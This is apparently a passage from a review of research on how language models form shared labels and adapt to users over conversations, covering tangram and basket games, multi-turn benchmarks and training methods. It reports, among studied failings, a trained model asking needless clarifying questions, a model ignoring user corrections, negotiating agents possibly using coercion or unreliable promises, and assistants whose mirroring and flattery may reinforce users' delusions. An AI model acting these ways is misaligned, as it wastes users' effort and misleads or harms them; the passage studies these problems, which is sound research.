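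The same doubt applies to the tangram transcripts that Tan and colleagues gave to four open models, because each figure kept the same letter throughout and the right letter followed every description. When the researchers repeated the test without the picture of the figures, first-round accuracy fell to chance or close to it. Most of the models also did worse overall, so these models had been using the picture to some extent. Llama 3.2 11B did better without the picture in most conditions, which suggests that it had relied mainly on the text.

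The models also did better when they read a game backwards than when they read it in random order, while people did not. A convention develops from the long description to the label, so a reader who follows that development should do worse when the order is reversed, while one who looks for matching words could do well in either direction. The models' results fit text matching, though the models may also have used the figures.

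Vaduguru and colleagues' version of Gemma-3-12B also listened poorly in shuffled games until they gave it extra training.

### Models that overhear people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, tested models on transcripts of longer and less tidy conversations, recorded in 2001, in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of baskets and dogs over four rounds. The transcripts had never been published, so the models could not have seen them in training. The students could talk freely. They used about half as many words in the second round as in the first, and they matched every picture correctly in every round.

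A model read the transcript one round at a time and had to list the ten pictures in the order the speaker described them. It chose from 13 numbered pictures, which appeared in a new order each round, so it could not reuse the number that had matched a phrase in an earlier round. Unlike Hua and Artzi's listeners, the models got no feedback on whether they were right.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, depending on the round and the pictures. The three open models never averaged more than 43%. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models improved consistently as they read more conversations between the same two people. The table shows the average change in accuracy per round, in percentage points, for models that started with the first round. A dagger marks a statistically significant change.

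| Model | Baskets | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +2.6† | +3.5† |
| GPT-4o | +1.9† | +3.4† |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +1.6 | +2.4† |
| GPT-4o-mini | +2.7† | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.3† | −0.1 |

The conclusion is too harsh on the three large commercial models, which improved significantly in five of their six tests. Wang and colleagues call an improvement consistent only if it also appears when a model starts with the second or third round. Starting later leaves only two or three rounds, which makes a real trend harder to detect. Individual runs were erratic, though, since even the best model improved steadily from the first round to the last in only 46% of them.

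Wang and colleagues contrast the models with the human overhearers in Schober and Clark's 1989 study, who heard every word of a conversation but could not take part. The overhearers' accuracy rose from about 80% in the first round to 90% in the fourth, or about 3 points per round. GPT-4o and Gemini improved at about the same rate on the dog conversations, so although the models were far less accurate, their rate of improvement does not distinguish them from people. A firmer comparison would require testing human overhearers on the basket and dog conversations, which Wang and colleagues did not have the resources to do.

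People who started listening to Schober and Clark's recordings in the third round did worst, at 68% to 73%, because they had missed the conversations in which the labels developed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better the earlier it started, as did GPT-4o with the baskets. The other models did not.

Wang and colleagues then varied the task for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Giving the correct answers after each round made no significant difference, and keeping the pictures in the same order made none in most cases. The shortcut needs both stable labels and correct answers, which the listener had in Hua and Artzi's easiest game. Wang and colleagues changed only one thing at a time, so they did not test that combination.

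Some of the models' difficulty apparently came from having to divide a long conversation into ten descriptions and keep count of them, not from the shorthand. Hua and Artzi's listeners never had to do this. When the models received one description at a time from the first round, GPT-4o gained 16 points on the dogs and Qwen gained 17 on the baskets and 13 on the dogs. Showing all four transcripts at once lowered accuracy, by 26 points for GPT-4o on the last basket round. A model may therefore be able to interpret a short phrase in a simple record of trials but lose track of it in real conversation.

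### Understanding a label and helping to make one

Even a perfect listener of this kind does only part of what a human listener does. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) describes a system that was built only to listen and clearly has these limits. The system searches the web for pictures that match a speaker's phrase and compares them with the tangrams. It also keeps separate lists of labels it has accepted, labels that might be right and labels it has ruled out.

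In one worked example with four tangrams, "lady facing right diamond head" leaves two possible figures. The speaker adds "pointy feet", which leaves only one, and the system accepts the label. This makes its record of shared labels easy to inspect. But the system never replies and cannot withdraw a label it has accepted, whereas people can renegotiate a conceptual pact at any time.

From a single message, the system chose the right figure 42% of the time, or 29% after Bingham removed search results that looked too much like tangrams. People were right 77% to 80% of the time in the first round. In an earlier version, *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), Bingham reported that the system beat people, but he had given their 20% error rate as their accuracy. The later version withdraws the claim.

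Bingham accepts that a passive listener does not reproduce how people settle on names. A complete system would also have to produce descriptions suited to its partner, ask questions and confirm what it has understood. Developers would have to test it in live games with people. This agrees with Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, in which a description becomes established only when the listener accepts it. A listener can also change the label. In the basket game, for example, GPT-5.2's questions led a person to add "feet" to "the front facing rabbit".

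A model can also understand a person's expression without ever adopting it. Zeng and colleagues describe a puzzle task in which people working with GPT-4.1 were more likely to adopt its expressions than it was to adopt theirs. The model also failed to clarify what it meant when people asked, and kept to its assumptions after they corrected it. A test in which the model only chooses pictures would miss all of these failures.

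### Whether the two roles can be compared

Hua and Artzi judged listeners by accuracy but speakers mainly by how short and stable their wording was. Models can do well in both roles when judged on accuracy alone. In the later basket games, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 speakers conveyed the right baskets to copies of themselves but used more words than necessary.

Listeners can be inefficient too, but a game that allows only one choice per message doesn't reveal this. In Zeng and colleagues' first basket study, GPT-5.2 made extra work for the people describing baskets to it by asking for confirmation when it didn't need to. Judged by the effort it causes its partner, that model adapts poorly both as a speaker and as a listener.

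Partial knowledge also helps more in the listening task. With four pictures, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in the first repetition without any history. A speaker has no short list to choose from and must decide what to leave out and whether the remaining words will be enough for this listener.

Feedback also helps the listener more than the speaker. After each trial, the listener learns what the speaker's phrase meant. A speaker whose nine-word description succeeds learns only that nine words were enough. It has to try two words, and risk a mistake, to find out whether they would also be enough.

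The instructions favoured the listener too. In their sample prompts, Hua and Artzi told the listener that earlier trials might help it understand the speaker, and told the speaker that it could adjust its messages to the listener's accuracy. Both prompts encouraged accuracy, which is all the listener's task requires, but researchers also expect the speaker to be brief. GPT-4 and Claude did write shorter messages when asked to be brief, so the instructions may explain part of the difference between the roles.

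People shorten their descriptions less after a misunderstanding, but a recorded speaker keeps shortening them even if the model has misunderstood. Hua and Artzi mention this as a possible extra difficulty for a listening model. Recorded messages also have an advantage, because almost all of them had already worked for an attentive human listener, whereas a live speaker has to discover which phrases the model understands.

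A fairer comparison would test both speaking and listening as multiple choice. Researchers could give a model the history of a human game and ask it to choose the next message from two candidates, the full description and the short phrase that the person used. They could then test the same model as a listener with that phrase. If it could interpret "dirty truck" but did not choose to send it, the difference would be hard to attribute to the scoring. Hua and Artzi's test of transcript probabilities partly did this for IDEFICS and LLaVA. Both models gave repetition a higher probability, though the test was biased towards it.

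### Which models show the difference

GPT-4 most clearly understands a partner's shorthand better than it produces its own. In the shuffled game, it used the history to interpret shorter phrases, but as a speaker it did not shorten its own without being told to. GPT-4o probably shows the same gap. It improved as it overheard the same people for longer, but it failed to form conventions as a speaker in Hua and colleagues' word game. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and LLaVA improved as listeners only when labels stayed fixed, so they may have learned little about how the speaker describes things. IDEFICS did badly as both listener and speaker.

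Most of the evidence on GPT-5 does not involve shorthand. In Wang, Mishra and colleagues' games, copies of the model succeeded in 95% of rounds, but their descriptions were so long that a listener hardly needed the history. For GPT-5's games with people, Jones and colleagues report accuracy averaged over both roles, so their results don't show how well it followed people's labels.

Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as both speaker and listener in live games with people, and its accuracy did not improve in either role. However, the model could not see the earlier pictures, which a listener needs to connect an old phrase with a basket.

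GPT-5.5 had those pictures in the later basket games, and it fits Hua and Artzi's account better. It shortened its descriptions only when instructed to, but as a listener it placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly from labels of two or three words. But the labels came from another copy of GPT-5.5, which may associate the same words with the same baskets. To test whether it can also follow a person's shorthand, researchers would need to give it human messages with and without the earlier conversation, shuffling the pictures each time.

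## Whether the adaptation reaches ordinary conversation

In a naming game, every message is meant to pick out one item, so the main way to save effort is to use fewer words. In ordinary conversation, people can also save effort by asking for several things at once, checking what their partner meant or correcting a misunderstanding, though some of these take extra words. Hua and colleagues tested their models in document-based conversations, which came closer to everyday use, but each test covered a single reply.

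### Longer messages that ask for more

*Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following* (Effenberger, Yan and colleagues, 2021) examines 795 games of CerealBar, in which a leader and a follower collect sets of matching cards. The leader sees the whole landscape and writes instructions, and the follower carries them out but cannot write back. Over four months, the players' average score rose from 3.8 to 12.3. Their instructions grew from 11.9 to 14.1 tokens, whereas descriptions of tangrams shrink.

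Leaders wrote more because they put several tasks into one instruction, such as fetching a card and then turning round for another. Instructions per card fell from 0.88 to 0.78. Tokens per card rose from 9.9 to 11.8 and then fell to 10.7, still slightly more than at the beginning. Effenberger and colleagues suggest the later fall may reflect conventions forming late on. Leaders developed no private nicknames, presumably because buildings and lights already have names that everyone knows.

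These players changed partners from game to game and became more skilled over the months, so the study provides little evidence about how two people adapt within one conversation. But it shows that message length alone is a poor measure of adaptation when a message can serve more than one purpose. A model that writes longer replies as a conversation goes on may be adapting well if each reply achieves more.

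### Who asks and who repairs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* examined logs of people's conversations with OpenAI models, taken from WildChat and Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the grounding acts in each message, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three researchers.

Users of the real assistants corrected or restated their requests in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% when the assistant was a person. They also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did, compared with 1.7 times as many in MultiWOZ. The assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, while people playing the assistant did so in 5%.

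The clarification figures are harder to interpret. The models clarified in 2% of their turns and their users in 6%, which the researchers present as too little clarification by the models. People who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, but their tasks were different, so this does not show that 2% was enough for the models. Users' frequent repairs are better evidence that the assistants were misunderstanding them.

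Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. The chance that a user's message signalled a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% in WildChat, and from 8% to 32% in Bing Chat, if the user's previous message had signalled one. An early failure may confuse the rest of the conversation, but a vague or difficult request would also produce several failures in a row, so preventing the first might not prevent the others.

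The researchers then built a test from 1,740 opening requests, choosing many because the user's next message had shown a need for clarification or follow-up. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the appropriate kind of question for only 2% of the requests that called for one. When the researchers trained a program to predict these needs and used its predictions to prompt Llama 3.1 8B to ask questions, the model's overall accuracy reached 54%. The other models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choices. The 54% figure overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had used similar programs to select requests whose outcome was easy to predict.

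Later assistants ask questions more readily, at least during long tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked its user a question in 52 of 100 sessions of simulated office work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23. GPT-5.2 also asked more specific questions, such as which of two definitions of a quarter to use. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its deployed programming assistant, Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. A session contains many steps, so these rates are not comparable with the 2% of turns in the older logs.

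### Requests that arrive in pieces

Asking questions matters most when a user has not yet said everything. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. GPT-4o-mini then simulated a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

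In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model given only this information can answer that Jay needs three hours. If the user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, so the model has to replace its first answer instead of defending or amending it.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations. On average, scores were 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages. When models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their original scores, so splitting the instruction lowered scores only slightly by itself.

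Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores, which measures how well a model does on a good run, with the 10th. The 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the difference between the two more than doubled. Models often answered too early, filled in missing information with assumptions and then relied on those early answers. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the others', and their scores fell just as much.

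*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), however, ran a version of this test with document search and found that assistants asked for clarification in 40.7% of their turns and attempted an answer in 44.2%. They asked far more often than the assistants in the WildChat and Bing Chat logs, probably because the opening requests in the test were so obviously incomplete.

### Tests of newer models

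Newer models still lose accuracy when a request arrives in pieces. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, scoring them from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o.

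Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies cause the loss. They replaced each of these replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last reply again. On average, scores rose by 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. Filler text as long as the original replies worked equally well, so what the replies said mattered more than their length. Removing the replies helped a good deal when the model had to call software functions, but it made the model's programming worse, perhaps because earlier drafts of code are useful.

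Real users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses conversations in which a user reveals a detail late, revises one (New York becomes Brooklyn) or switches to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding one. Every conversation ends with the original request, so the original answer is still correct. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice.

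| What the user does | Mathematics | Database queries | Web-style search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Reveals details late | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Revises details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switches tasks | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.5 handled late details and revisions well in mathematics. Switching tasks lowered its scores more in mathematics and database queries, while late details lowered its search score the most. The software results come from only 50 problems, so small differences between them mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 also lost between 16% and 19% of their mathematics scores when the user added details late, made revisions and switched tasks.

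When users switched to a new request, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries was 65%. Restating the current request in full at every turn raised it to 75%, still short of 80%. So the model partly loses track of what the user wants and partly fails to act on it when the conversation also contains outdated requests. The users in this test mostly followed a fixed script and did not respond to what the model wrote, so the model could not have helped itself by asking a good question. The test therefore measures how well a model follows its partner, which is only half of what adaptation requires.

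Models also have trouble with real follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 on the second follow-up. The test did not also present the follow-ups as complete, separate questions, so the lower score may only mean that they were harder.

### Missing ability or missing habit

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that these failures occur because models misread what users intend, even though they are able to do the tasks. A training experiment in *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this view. It taught Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer while details were missing, then answer as it would have if given the full request at once. This raised the model's accuracy on requests given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%.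 The gain was almost as large when the model wrote the holding replies for the training examples itself, so it did not depend on copying a stronger model.

GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern in the basket games, where it could shorten its labels but did so only when instructed. In both cases, the model already had the ability and mainly had to learn when to use it. But waiting is always right in a test where more details are sure to come. Many real requests are complete from the start, and users would soon tire of an assistant that waited every time.

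### Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

A judge who sees one reply at a time may prefer a quick guess to a useful question, which is one explanation for the effect of preference training on grounding acts. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score each reply by what it leads to. During training, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal g that the model cannot see. It continues the conversation for a few turns after a candidate reply m, and the method averages the results over possible continuations f:

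score(m) = E_f [R(h, m, f; g)]

Here h is the conversation so far, and R rates the whole conversation:

R = success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The success term scores the final result against a reference answer. The middle term is a penalty that increases with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to 1. Another model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

Suppose that λ, the penalty per token, is 0.0003. A reply that guesses what the user wants leads to a wrong result after 2,000 tokens, with engagement of 0.5, so it scores 0 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. A reply that asks a question doesn't itself answer the user, but it leads to the right result in 900 tokens, with engagement of 0.7, so it scores 1 − 0.27 + 0.7 = 1.43.

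Wu and colleagues used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and PPO. With simulated users, the best version for mathematics solved 16.5% of hard problems, up from 11% before training, and cut the average conversation from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Prompting the original model to ask questions worked less well, and one participant complained that the prompted model asked "the same questions over and over".

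The trained model also asked too many unnecessary questions. On another test set, Wu and colleagues found that it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. A participant in the writing study reported having to repeat information, which suggests that the model had learned to ask without always taking into account what the user had already said.

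This reward also penalizes what the user has to write, so it is closer to the joint effort that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described than a penalty on the speaker's words alone is. But Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the model settled on shorter names for things that came up repeatedly, and all the tokens it saved could have come from fewer failed drafts.

### Trading words against goals

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, look for a better balance between brevity and success in conversations where two agents, each with a private goal, negotiate or settle a conflict. They train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with help from a larger one that suggests two revisions of each message. One revision says the same thing more briefly, and the other may change what the agent proposes.

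A simulated partner answers each version once. The method then estimates how far each exchange has advanced the agent's goal. Among the revisions that pass its checks, it favours the one with the most progress per token. The larger model uses that revision to guide its feedback to the small model.

The table shows results from 450 conversations in SOTOPIA, a set of social scenarios in which another model scores goal achievement from 0 to 10. Token counts include only what the agent wrote, while turn counts also include the partner's turns.

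| Version of the agent | Goal score | Tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 300 | 13.1 |
| Told to be concise | 4.69 | 235 | 13.0 |
| Trained on briefer wording only | 5.33 | 250 | 14.6 |
| Trained on changes of strategy only | 5.07 | 311 | 13.0 |
| Trained on both | 5.61 | 281 | 14.2 |

Telling the agent to be concise saved the most words and helped it reach its goals in these scenarios. In a second set, a similar instruction lowered its success rate from 48.4% to 45.2%. Training on both kinds of revision raised the rate to 54.2%, and the trained agent used 12% fewer tokens than the untrained one. A message can therefore be short because the agent phrased it efficiently or because it left out something the partner needed, and counting tokens does not distinguish the two.

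After training, the agent with the briefest wording also needed the most turns, so its brevity may have required extra replies from its partner. Gong and colleagues used only simulated partners, and they warn that a score for reaching private goals may not reflect coercion or unreliable promises. Reaching those goals in fewer words therefore doesn't show that an agent is considerate of its partner.

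### Benefits and harms for users

The argument for more adaptation is that it would reduce the work users do. They now have to repair misunderstandings and read answers to questions they did not ask. The writing study suggests that an assistant can save them time by finding out what they want. If the user and assistant settled on short names for things, the user would also not have to read the same full description in every reply.

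But a name that two partners have agreed on can confuse other people, as it often confused the newcomers in Boyce and colleagues' study. The same could happen when someone passes a conversation with an assistant to a colleague, or returns to it after a month. The person may have forgotten the original description, even though the model can still look back at it. A model that adapts well would have to recognise these cases and return to the full description, but training that only rewards shorter names would not teach it to do so.

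Feeling understood can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with fixed requirements. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. The assistant's recommendations followed those preferences, but two of every three broke a requirement. For example, a lock might come with the installation someone wanted but miss the one-week deadline.

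People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including those with mistakes. They were more likely to overlook a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. It was partly reasonable for them to check less, because their recommendations fitted their preferences better and needed fewer changes, but anyone could have found the mistakes by comparing the recommendation with the written requirements. Satisfaction ratings like those in the CollabLLM study can therefore rise while people's decisions get worse.

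A more serious worry is that an assistant that mirrors its user will strengthen false beliefs. Eberstadt cites a 2026 proposal by Augustin and colleagues that similar language, highly personalised replies and flattery may combine in an "amplification spiral" that helps build delusions. Eberstadt found similar language in all 16 of the Llama and Gemma models studied, whose replies were closer to the user's last turn in words and meaning than people's replies were. However, Eberstadt did not measure beliefs, and a reply can repeat a user's words in order to disagree.

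The risk depends on what the shared expression takes for granted. Calling a tangram "the ice skater" commits nobody to an important claim. But if a user starts to write about "the people who are following me", an assistant that adopts the phrase also accepts that someone is following the user, and each later use makes that claim look more settled. Researchers could test this by giving users replies that make the same argument against a false belief, with half of the replies in the user's own terms and half in neutral ones, and measuring whether the belief changes.
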